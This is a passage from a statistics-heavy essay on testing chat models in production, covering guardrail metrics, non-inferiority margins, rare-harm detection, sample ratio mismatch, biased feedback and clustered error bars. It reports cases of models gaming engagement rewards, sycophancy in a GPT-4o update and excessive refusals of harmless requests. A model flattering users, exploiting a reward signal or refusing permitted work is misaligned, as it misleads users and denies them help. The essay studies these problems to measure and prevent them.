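The same team explains why predicted reactions make a poor training target. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and tend to save it for the final answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to give a long answer when it should ask what the user meant. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Both habits fit what happened with hearts. The team now uses predicted reactions only to help select training examples. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral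 Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several periods, so that developers can see which of them a model is exploiting.

### How to test a guardrail

A guardrail metric must not get worse, whatever happens to the main metric. Large companies need guardrails because a team can improve its own numbers by making another team's worse. InfoQ (2021) describes a system that Airbnb built for this reason. Spotify teams roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch, according to the company's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. They do this to protect secondary metrics, such as crash rates and retention, from harm that no offline test had flagged.

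Many teams start by approving a model unless a guardrail metric shows a statistically significant decline. This rule is seriously flawed because small or noisy experiments rarely find a significant decline, so a model passes more easily when the team collects less data.

In a non-inferiority test, the team decides in advance how much harm it could tolerate, called the margin, and proceeds only if the data rule out anything worse. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes the goal as finding evidence of no harm, rather than not finding evidence of harm. The method comes from medicine, where a company may want to show that a new drug works about as well as an established one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends fixing the margin in the trial's protocol and requires the 95% confidence interval to exclude any result worse than the margin.

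Suppose a developer measures the share of answers that are factually correct and sets a margin of 1 percentage point. In the experiment, accuracy falls by 0.3 points.

| Standard error | 95% interval for the change | Significant decline? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | −0.79 to +0.19 | No | Yes, passes |
| 0.5 points | −1.28 to +0.68 | No | No, fails |

Under the usual test, both results count as "no significant change", but only the first rules out a loss of a full point. The second model may be harmful, but its true effect could well be zero or even positive, so the developer should collect more data.

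To set the margin, people have to discuss how much accuracy they would give up for a more likeable model, and Schultzberg considers that discussion more valuable than the test itself. A team that picks the margin after seeing the results can choose one that its model passes. Even a sensible margin can permit a slow decline, because ten releases that each lose 0.3 points lose 3 points in total. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

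Very large experiments raise the opposite problem. If accuracy falls by 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from about −0.5 to −0.1. The decline is statistically significant but well within the margin. Spotify's rule would block this release. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rule, which requires at least one success metric to improve significantly, every guardrail to pass its non-inferiority test, no metric to decline significantly, and the experiment itself to pass validity checks. A developer willing to trade 0.3 points of accuracy for something else would need a less strict rule.

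Each additional guardrail makes it more likely that a good model will fail by chance. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a model that harms none of them will pass all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues show that giving each test more power fixes this. With one success metric and four guardrails, a team that wants 80% power overall should divide the 20% risk of a miss by five, which gives each test 96% power. That takes about 75% more users than giving each test 80% power.

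The significance level of the guardrail tests doesn't need to be corrected for the number of guardrails. A model must pass every guardrail, so adding more doesn't make a harmful model more likely to pass the one it violates. Success metrics do need a correction, because improving any one of them is enough, and each added metric creates another chance for a false success. A team with five success metrics should test each at a fifth of the usual significance level.

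An experiment can continue after a guardrail metric fails. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on a recommender system. Their setup blocks a change only when the deterioration is severe, refers moderate cases to human reviewers, and only monitors less important metrics. This avoids discarding useful changes, but the guardrail would have little effect if reviewers approved most of the cases they received.

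### Four guardrails for an assistant

Factual accuracy is the strongest candidate for a guardrail, because users often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong. Meta's experience with hearts shows that a reaction may reveal little about accuracy. The main objection is the amount of checking required. If 90% of answers are correct, someone must check about 29,000 answers from each model to get a standard error of 0.25 points on the difference between them. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number and avoids the problem in Li's example, where the better model attracts harder requests. But a fixed set of questions gets out of date. A model can also raise its accuracy by saying less, so the developer should check whether the answers are complete.

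By version 7, Meta's character model scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics, down from 68.0% for the Llama model it came from, and 66.6% on a programming test, down from 86.0%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training for engagement "did not catastrophically degrade general capabilities". Some developers may argue that accuracy matters less in a product for entertainment, and these losses may be a fair trade for a model that plays characters. But a maximum acceptable drop set in advance would be much easier to check than whether a loss is catastrophic.

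Sycophancy needs its own test because the main metric may reward it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI had no such test when it released its flattering GPT-4o update. A wrong-guess test like the one in xAI's model card is easy to run and has a clear right answer, but it is a poor measure of whether a model will praise a terrible business plan, where the line between tact and flattery is a matter of judgement. A model can also score well by contradicting everyone, so the test should include questions where the user's guess is correct, and the developer should count needless disagreement as an error.

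Refusals need two measures, one for harmful requests that the model fulfils and one for harmless requests that it refuses. Either measure alone is easy to satisfy, because a model can avoid all safety violations by refusing everything, or all false refusals by refusing nothing. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart after a chatbot refuses a request. In Meta's experiment, the moderate version had fewer false refusals than the baseline but more safety violations, as one would expect if it had simply become more compliant.

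The false refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Over 15 versions of the character model, false refusals fell from more than 20% to under 5% on prompts from users, but on Meta's internal prompts they were still about 20%. Refusals are also harder to distinguish from answers than they used to be, because OpenAI trains its newer models to give a partial or general answer when a full one could be dangerous. A program that counts refusals may classify such an answer either way, so somebody has to judge whether it was appropriate.

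Over-reliance is the hardest of the four to measure, but it belongs on the list because a dependent user looks like a satisfied one in most engagement data. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. A limit on hours of use would also penalise a model for being useful to programmers.

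A better guardrail would combine a count of signs of dependence in users' messages, such as neglecting friends or obligations in favour of the chatbot, with survey responses from a sample of users about their lives outside it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The definition of emotional reliance remains open to dispute. When mental health clinicians rated the model's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

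### Detecting harms that affect few users

The worst harms are often too rare to show up in an experiment of ordinary size. OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. If a new model doubled that rate to 0.14%, a trial with 500 users could easily include no cases, because the expected number is only 0.7. Finding none would rule out only rates above about 0.6%.

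The number of users needed in each group to detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, with 90% power and the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, this gives about 45,000. The experiment would then compare roughly 32 cases in one group with 63 in the other. Smaller increases need far more people:

| Increase over 0.07% | Users needed in each group |
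|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 |
| 50% | 150,000 |
| 25% | 540,000 |
| 10% | 3.2 million |

A company the size of OpenAI could run even the largest of these tests, since 3.2 million people are less than half a percent of its users, but most developers could not. A 10% increase would also matter at that scale, because it would mean another 56,000 people a week.

Detection errors further increase the number of users needed. OpenAI explains that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose half of the 0.07% are false alarms and the new model doubles only the real cases. The measured rate then rises by only 50%, from 0.07% to 0.105%, and the experiment needs 150,000 users in each group instead of 45,000.

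The count can also rise for an innocent reason, such as people trusting the new model enough to mention symptoms they would have hidden from the old one. The developer therefore has to examine the model's responses as well as count the conversations. Bad responses are rarer than the conversations themselves, so an experiment designed to count them would need even more users. The developer would also be knowingly giving some people in crisis a model that might respond badly.

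For these reasons, OpenAI also tests its models offline on conversations selected for their difficulty. In a set of more than 1,000 about mental health, its automated grader rated an October 2025 update to GPT-5 as behaving as intended in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous version. A thousand hard cases can reveal a difference that might take hundreds of thousands of ordinary users to detect. OpenAI chose these cases because models tend to fail on them, so the 8% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

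## Checking who was assigned and who gave feedback

An experiment can include enough users to detect a rare harm and still produce a wrong result. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but crashes, data filters and users' own choices can remove different people from each group. A developer should check for this before looking at the results, because people search much harder for faults in a result they dislike.

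### Sample ratio mismatch

If a program splits users evenly, the groups should be almost the same size. A difference too large to be plausibly due to chance is a sample ratio mismatch. For example, an experiment with a planned even split has a mismatch if it records 500,000 users of model A and 495,000 of model B, even though the gap between 50.25% and 49.75% looks harmless.

The chi-square test compares each count with the number the plan predicts, here half of 995,000, or 497,500. For each group, the analyst squares the gap, divides it by the predicted number, and adds the results:

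(500,000 − 497,500)² / 497,500 + (495,000 − 497,500)² / 497,500 ≈ 25.1.

If the split had worked as planned, chance would produce a statistic this large in fewer than one in a million experiments. The developer should not use the result until somebody has found the cause. The percentages alone are not enough to detect a faulty split. A split of 5,000 users against 4,950 would give the same percentages, but the statistic would be only 0.25 and the p-value about 0.6.

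Microsoft's experimentation platform runs this test first and reveals an experiment's results only if the experiment passes, according to *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*. The platform raises an alarm when p is below 0.0005. The SRM Checker, a browser extension, used a looser threshold of 0.01, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Microsoft's stricter threshold misses few real faults, because they usually produce far smaller p-values.

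Missing 1% of one group can justify rejecting data from almost a million people. Suppose that 40% of users return the next week under both models, and that the 5,000 missing people all tried model B once and left. B's return rate then appears to be 200,000/495,000, or 40.4%. The apparent gain of 0.4 points is about four standard errors, though B is no better than A.

The bias can also hide a real improvement. Microsoft's news site MSN increased the number of cards in its image carousel from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. But the group sizes did not match the planned split, because some people had used the new carousel so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. Once the team fixed the filter, the results showed that engagement had risen. A chat company whose filter removes anyone who sends hundreds of messages a day could similarly exclude the programmers who use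 its product most.

Mismatches are fairly common. Microsoft found them in about 6% of its A/B tests, and LinkedIn used to have them in about 10% of the tests it analysed on a subset of users.

### How a chat product loses users

The online guide *Taxonomy Of Causes* lists more than twenty faults that can produce a mismatch, and several apply directly to chatbots. In one case, a new feature crashed an app on an older operating system and destroyed the affected users' records. In a hypothetical case, a search engine counts users only after their results load, so a slower algorithm's 300-millisecond delay leaves impatient users uncounted. A reasoning model may take half a minute or time out, so a chat company should record users when they send a prompt, before either model starts to answer.

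Routing rules cause a similar problem. Some products send difficult or sensitive prompts to a different model. If the new version changes the routing rule, and analysts include only people whose prompts reached the model under test, the two groups will contain different kinds of people. Whether a user is included must depend only on what happened before the versions diverged.

Users may also switch models themselves. If people who dislike B go back to A through a menu and the analysts drop them, B's win rate will be too high. Analysts should keep switchers in their original group. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) confirms that a comparison of everyone who reached the point where the versions diverge remains valid, even if some never received their version. This comparison measures the effect of offering the model, which is smaller than the effect of using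 it. If B helps those who stay by 2 points and 20% of users switch away without any benefit, the measured gain is 1.6 points.

To find the cause of a mismatch, Microsoft's analysts first check whether it is confined to one segment, such as users of one browser. If the full groups have the right sizes and only a selected subset doesn't, the selection rule is the likely cause. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) also suggests checking when the mismatch started and whether other experiments developed one that day.

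Passing the test doesn't prove the groups are still comparable. If A loses 5,000 people with old phones and B loses 5,000 impatient people, the counts will still match.

### What an A/A test reveals

In an A/A test, both groups get the same version, so any difference comes from chance or a fault in the experiment. About 5% of these tests should be significant at the usual 0.05 level. If a team runs 200 of them and 30 are significant instead of about ten, its calculations probably understate the variance. This can happen when analysts treat a hundred prompts from one person as a hundred independent observations.

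A/A tests also show how much a metric varies between random splits, which the team needs to know to size a real experiment. They can reveal assignment faults too, such as a bug that gives one group slightly too few users. In their 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding problems in working systems and recommend running such tests continuously.

An A/A test can't reveal a fault that appears only when the versions differ. The same paper describes a change to Bing that ran extra code whenever someone clicked on a search result. The page became slightly slower, yet clicks seemed to rise. When a user leaves a page, some browsers cancel unfinished requests, including the one that records the click. Safari sometimes lost more than half of its click records this way. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. In an A/A test, both groups would have lost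 clicks at the same rate.

Internet Explorer didn't cancel such requests, so an increase found only in other browsers was a strong clue. Similarly, if a new chat model gets more thumbs-up in the phone app but not on the website, the team should check the logging before crediting the model.

### Carryover and interference

Earlier experiments can make a new experiment's groups unequal from the start. Bing used to sort users into fixed buckets and reuse them for successive experiments. After one 47-day experiment, the two groups continued to differ in sessions per user for about three weeks. In another, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and those users' behaviour hadn't fully recovered after three months.

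Randomising users afresh for every experiment remedies this by spreading the annoyed users across both groups. Kohavi and colleagues also recommend a retrospective A/A test, in which the team applies the planned split to data from the last few days. If the groups already differ on an important metric, with a p-value below 0.2, the team draws another split.

When a chatbot has a memory, much more than annoyance can carry over. A new model may start with notes about the user that the old model wrote, or continue a conversation full of the old model's answers. Fresh randomisation keeps the comparison fair because both groups start with the same kind of history, but the comparison then measures how well the new model works with the old model's notes. A separate analysis of people who joined after the experiment began would show how well it works with its own notes. When the experiment ends, the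 old model may use notes written by the new one, unless the company stores each version's notes separately.

Interference occurs when one user's version affects another user. Suppose the new model raises the share of tasks its users finish by 4 points, but those users pass some of its answers to colleagues in the control group, whose share rises by 1 point as a result. The measured gain is then only 3 points. A company can prevent most of this by assigning each workplace to a single version, but the estimate will be less precise because there are fewer workplaces than workers.

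Versions can also interfere with each other when they share computers. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) warn in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that a shared cache, which stores recent results for reuse, can make the version with more users faster. A new model on 5% of traffic might therefore respond more slowly in the test than it would after a full release.

### When only a few users give feedback

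The preference figure can be badly wrong even when all these checks pass, because most users never give feedback, as Meta found with hearts. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns. Comparing only the users who chose to click loses the protection that randomisation gives to a comparison of everyone in the two groups.

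Suppose 100,000 people use each model, and 70% of each model's users are satisfied. Anyone who clicks gives a thumbs-up if satisfied and a thumbs-down if not. Among B's satisfied users, 2% click, perhaps because B ends its answers by asking whether they helped. The rate is 1% for everyone else.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 700 | 1,400 |
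| Dissatisfied users | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 300 | 300 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 70% | 82% |

The thumbs-up share rises by 12 points with no change in satisfaction, and it would do so however many users took part.

In this example, the number of raters is a warning sign, because 1,700 people rated B and only 1,000 rated A. But equal numbers wouldn't rule out a problem. If satisfied users of B clicked at 1.3% and dissatisfied ones at 0.3%, B would get 910 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down. Each model would have 1,000 raters, and B's share of thumbs-up would be 91%.

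*Trustworthy online experiments* illustrates the general mistake with travel booking. If a company randomises visitors but compares cancellations only among those who booked, the comparison may be misleading because the new version may have changed who books. Analysts can safely divide users by what they did before the experiment, such as how often they visited, but not by anything the new version could affect.

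Selective feedback also affects training. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or had no use for a copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this ambiguity and the non-random sample of people who react as the two main obstacles to training a reward model on behaviour like copying.

### Counting everyone, surveying some and bounding the rest

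The simplest remedy is to divide the number of thumbs-up by the number of users in the group. In the first example, A gets 0.7 thumbs-up per 100 users and B gets 1.4. This comparison is valid, and B did cause more thumbs-up, but thumbs-up per user is a poor measure of satisfaction, which hasn't changed. Counting per user works better with behaviour that the company can observe for everybody, such as return visits. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found thumbs on fewer than 2% of reports from the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. Clicks on links to the papers cited in the reports were a better predictor of whether people would come back.

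To measure satisfaction itself, the developer can survey a random sample from each group. With 2,000 answers from each, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points. The sample must include people who have stopped using the product. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which a survey of active users finds 68% satisfied when the true figure is 60%.

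Some people won't reply, so the developer should calculate how much their missing answers could change the result. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people reply in each group, and 70% of those are satisfied with A and 75% with B. If everyone who didn't reply about A was dissatisfied, its true rate would be 42%, and if they were all satisfied, 82%. For B the limits are 45% and 85%. B could therefore be anywhere from 37 points worse to 43 points better. At these satisfaction rates, more than 95% of people would have to reply to rule out a tie without assumptions about the rest.

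The range narrows under the reasonable assumption that silent users' satisfaction is within 10 points of that of the people who replied. B is then between 3 points worse and 13 points better. This doesn't settle which is better, but readers can judge the assumption for themselves. For the thumbs ratings in the table, the limits without assumptions are almost useless because A's satisfaction could be anything from 0.7% to 99.7%.

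Weighting is another partial remedy. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) applies a method called raking to voluntary product surveys, adjusting the weight of each reply until the sample matches the user population on known traits. This helps when, for example, young people reply more often than older people and hold different opinions. It wouldn't correct the bias in the example above, where the chance of clicking depends on satisfaction.

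Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of developers' follow-up prompts. It found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. About 7% of turns were negative and only about 1% positive, probably because people whose code works have less reason to mention it. The method is therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how many people are happy.

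### Who rates chatbot answers

Little has been published about who gives feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs rating, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. Among the 78 people who hadn't used any of the feedback features, the most common reason was that they didn't know about them. The researchers recruited mainly people who had given feedback, at a time when most ChatGPT users were early adopters, and they warn that the sample doesn't represent users in general.

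Public arenas have a similar bias. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that volunteers on the French government's arena tend to be people already interested in AI. Differences in who votes can change which model wins. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, and by about half as much within ethnic and political groups.

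A change in the model can also change the mix of raters. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Over a year, a growing share had the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The researchers couldn't tell why. One possibility is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them and other conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

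None of these studies establishes whether people who click are more satisfied than people who don't. A company could find out by surveying a random sample of its users and comparing the two groups' answers.

Even the same people's standards change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, on pairs of models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

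A developer who compares this year's thumbs-up rate with last year's may therefore see a decline in a model that hasn't changed. Testing both models in the same weeks avoids the problem. For comparisons over longer periods, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could make the same correction by keeping a few old models in every round of testing.

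## Putting error bars on a win rate

Even when the right people answer and no fault disturbs the assignment, a win rate is only an estimate. The uncertainty is easiest to calculate when every vote comes from a different person judging a different prompt, so that no vote helps to predict another. The standard error is then

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the win rate and n is the number of votes. If 500 people vote and 56% prefer the new model, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 60%.

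A developer planning a test needs to work in the other direction, from the margin to the number of votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for a test with 90% power at the 5% significance level:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 1.28 from the power. The 4 comes from the variance of a nearly even vote, which is about one quarter.

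| True win rate | Margin δ | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |

A large margin takes few votes to detect. About 120 independent votes would have been enough to distinguish xAI's 64.78% win rate from an even match. Estimating the rate to two decimal places takes far more, since a standard error of 0.01 points would require about 23 million votes.

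The formula counts only decisive votes, so ties increase the number of comparisons needed. Lee found a median tie rate of 21% among closely matched pairs on Chatbot Arena. At that rate, getting 731 decisive votes takes about 930 comparisons. Counting ties as half-wins doesn't change that total, because it shrinks both the margin and the variance. The formula also assumes a single test at the planned end of the experiment. Checking the results repeatedly or choosing among many variants makes false positives more likely.

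Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting it into the formula. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which puts the required sample at 731 votes. But after 50 votes the interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be 66 or many thousands. It is safer to base the formula on the smallest margin that would change the decision, and to use the pilot to spot a very large difference early.

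### How often the margin is small

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. Most were easy to tell apart: the median margin was 0.32, equivalent to a win rate of 82%, which would take 26 votes to detect. But six of the pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which would take about 506 votes to detect. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code before they choose, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less, although some of these margins are based on as few as ten votes.

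The share is probably higher in post-training, where a developer often compares two builds that differ by one change to the training data. Arena visitors compare rival companies' models, which vary widely in quality.

Whether the developer can save votes by directing them to particular kinds of prompts depends on how much the margin varies between them. Near an even match, the information in a vote is roughly proportional to the square of the margin on that kind of prompt, so if the new model wins 56% of the time on both coding and conversation, moving votes from one to the other gains nothing. Lee proves that when a preference is spread evenly over the kinds of prompts in this way, no scheme does substantially better than sampling them in their natural proportions.

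Suppose instead that half of the prompts are about coding, where the new model wins 62%, and that it wins 50% on the rest. The overall win rate is still 56%, but about 180 coding votes would be enough to detect a difference, compared with 731 votes across all prompts. But they would establish only that voters prefer the new model on coding, not its overall win rate.

Lee tested a two-stage scheme on existing votes. It samples a few votes on every kind of prompt, then takes the rest from the kinds with the largest apparent margins. On Chatbot Arena it did no better on average than proportional sampling, and sometimes worse, because noise in the first stage led it to sample the wrong prompts. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, it raised the average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still so low that the test is nearly useless.

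Changing the prompts is more promising. When both models handle an everyday request well, the vote is close to a coin toss, so a set of questions chosen to expose differences wastes fewer votes. Lee found that, for the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, and argues that the lower variation on MT-Bench makes differences easier to detect.

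The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote for a given pair, so the Arena figure includes ordinary disagreement between voters, which Lee counts separately for MT-Bench. The margins were also no larger on MT-Bench, where the median was 0.285, compared with 0.321 on the Arena, and 3 of the 15 pairs were within 0.10. Curated prompts help when they suit the difference the developer wants to detect, but the win rate then describes those prompts and not the ones users send.

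Lee warns against concluding that two models are equally good when a test finds no significant difference, because many such tests were too small. A test with 500 votes fails to detect a true win rate of 55% about four times in ten. If it ends at 52%, the interval runs from about 48% to 56%, which includes both a slight loss and a gain large enough that most teams would ship the model. To claim that users like two models equally, the developer must set a margin in advance, as for a guardrail, but on both sides of 50%. Showing that a win rate lies between 48% and 52% takes at least 2,400 votes, even if they split evenly.

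### Many votes from one person

Votes are rarely independent. One person may vote fifty times, and if that person likes long answers and the new model writes them, most of those votes will favor it. In a study with paid raters, a hundred people may judge the same prompt, and their votes all depend on how well each model happened to answer it.

The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance increases the variance. If each person gives m votes, it is

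1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the total variation in votes that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0, the votes are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, everyone always votes the same way, and ten votes from one person are worth one.

Suppose 100 people give ten votes each, 56% of the votes favour the new model, and ρ, the correlation between votes from the same person, is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 1,000 votes carry as much information as 357 independent ones. The 95% interval widens from 53–59% to 51–61%.

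Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, caution that this formula has limited practical value because in real data some people contribute far more than others. Suppose 90 people give one vote each and 10 people give 91 each. The average is still ten, but m should now be the sum of the squared vote counts divided by the total number of votes. That is about 83, because most votes come from people who gave 91. With ρ at only 0.05, the design effect is 5.1, compared with 1.45 if everyone had given ten votes.

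### Three ways to calculate the right error

Analysts can avoid guessing ρ by estimating the error from the votes themselves. Much of the current practice in model evaluation follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which brought several standard methods from the social sciences to tests of language models. One is the cluster-robust standard error. For votes, it is

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over people of (Σ over their votes of (vote − p))²),

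where a vote is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old. The analyst adds up each person's deviations from the average before squaring them. With a win rate of 56%, someone who votes for the new model ten times has ten deviations of 0.44. Squared separately, they add up to 1.9. Added first and then squared, they come to 19.4. If a person's deviations point in different directions, they largely cancel and add little.

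Miller applied the same method to test questions that come in groups, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, which means a design effect of about nine. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger. The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance, so analysts should always calculate it.

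A/B tests often report ratios, such as thumbs-up per answer, and the number of answers varies from user to user. Analysts commonly use the delta method here, which *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes as especially popular because it is quick to compute. It treats the ratio as one average per user divided by another. If R is the overall ratio, and user i received Nᵢ answers and gave Sᵢ thumbs-up, then with K users

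SE ≈ standard deviation of (Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ) / (√K × average of Nᵢ).

The quantity in brackets is the user's surplus of thumbs-up over what the overall ratio predicts. At a ratio of 2%, someone with 100 answers is expected to give two thumbs-up, so giving five is a surplus of three. Suppose 10,000 users receive an average of ten answers each, and their surpluses have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the ratio is then 0.09 percentage points. Treating the 100,000 answers as independent would give 0.044 points, less than half as much.

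Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data from 1,000 users, a sixth of whom contributed about thirty observations each and the others only a few. The true standard error was 0.0090. The delta method estimated it at 0.0091, while treating the observations as independent gave 0.0052. An interval labelled 95% but calculated from 0.0052 would contain the true value only about 75% of the time.

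Before computing an error bar, a developer has to decide whether a preference claim is about the average vote or the average voter, and say which. In the simulation, heavy users were more positive than the rest, so about 67% of all observations were positive, but the average user's own rate was just under 50%. Both figures are correct, but the first gives heavy users more weight.

The bootstrap over users needs no formula for the standard error. A program draws users at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original sample, then calculates the win rate from all their votes. It repeats this several hundred times, and the standard deviation of the resulting win rates estimates the standard error.

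The bootstrap must resample whole users. Bakshy and Eckles (*Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, 2013) made 500 A/A comparisons from Facebook's records of clicks on ads, search results and news stories. When the bootstrap resampled each observation separately, nearly half of the comparisons on two weeks of search data came out significant, though no difference existed. These false positives became more common over time, as the same users kept adding observations. Resampling whole users brought the false positive rate back to about 5%.

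Resampling only users can still produce intervals that miss the true value too often if the new version affects some items more than others. In a simulation where ads responded differently to the new version, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value 87.5% of the time. An A/A test can't detect this problem. Bakshy and Eckles address it by resampling users and items together, which gives slightly wide intervals.

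For a language model, the items are prompts. In live traffic almost every prompt is different, so resampling users is usually enough. In a rater study with a fixed list, the choice of prompts may add more uncertainty than the choice of raters. Adding a thousand volunteers to Feng and Pilanci's survey would have given a very precise estimate of the preference on its own questions, but little information about how people would judge answers to other questions.

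Lee reports that clustering made no difference on Chatbot Arena, but checked only for clustering by prompt. More than 99.9% of prompts appeared just once for a given pair of models, so there was almost no such clustering to detect. A few enthusiasts who cast hundreds of votes would be a more likely source of error.

### Recalculating Meta's result

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows how much can depend on this correction. Han and colleagues randomised users, but calculated significance as if each of a million prompts per version were an independent trial. They don't report how many prompts each user sent or how similar one user's reactions were to each other. The calculation below, which is therefore not from the paper, uses the published rates to find how large the design effect could be before each gain stopped being statistically significant.

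The baseline received hearts on 0.1% of its answers and the moderate version on 0.1097%. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0046 percentage points, which gives z ≈ 2.12, a little above the 1.96 needed for significance. A design effect of D divides z by √D, so the result stops being significant when D exceeds (2.12/1.96)², or about 1.17. For the aggressive version, z ≈ 5.87, so D would have to exceed about 9.

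| Design effect | Moderate: z | Moderate: 95% interval for the gain | Aggressive: z | Aggressive: 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | +0.7% to +18.7% | 5.87 | +19% to +37% |
| 1.2 | 1.93 | −0.1% to +19.5% | 5.36 | +18% to +38% |
| 2 | 1.50 | −3.0% to +22.4% | 4.15 | +15% to +41% |
| 4 | 1.06 | −8.2% to +27.6% | 2.93 | +9% to +47% |

The design effect reaches 1.2 with only five prompts per user and ρ = 0.05. For an event as rare as a heart, ρ is roughly the chance that a user who gave a heart to one answer also gives one to another of their answers. A ρ of 0.05 puts that chance at about one in twenty, compared with one in a thousand for answers in general. That is easy to believe, because users who know how to leave a heart may do it often. At ten prompts per user, a ρ of about 0.02 would be enough, and the design effect would be larger still if some users sent more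 prompts than others.

The 9.7% gain may well be real. The aggressive version, trained with three times the weight on predicted hearts, gained about three times as much, which is evidence that the training worked. Meta may also have collected more than the million prompts per version used in its calculation, which would raise both limits. But the moderate version's p-value of 0.034 is weak evidence by itself. Meta could settle the question without another experiment by grouping the existing reactions by user.

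### Reducing the noise

By chance, one group may contain more people who readily leave reactions. A company with records from before the experiment can correct for part of this imbalance. The usual method is CUPED ("controlled experiment using pre-experiment data"), which *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes as widely adopted in the industry.

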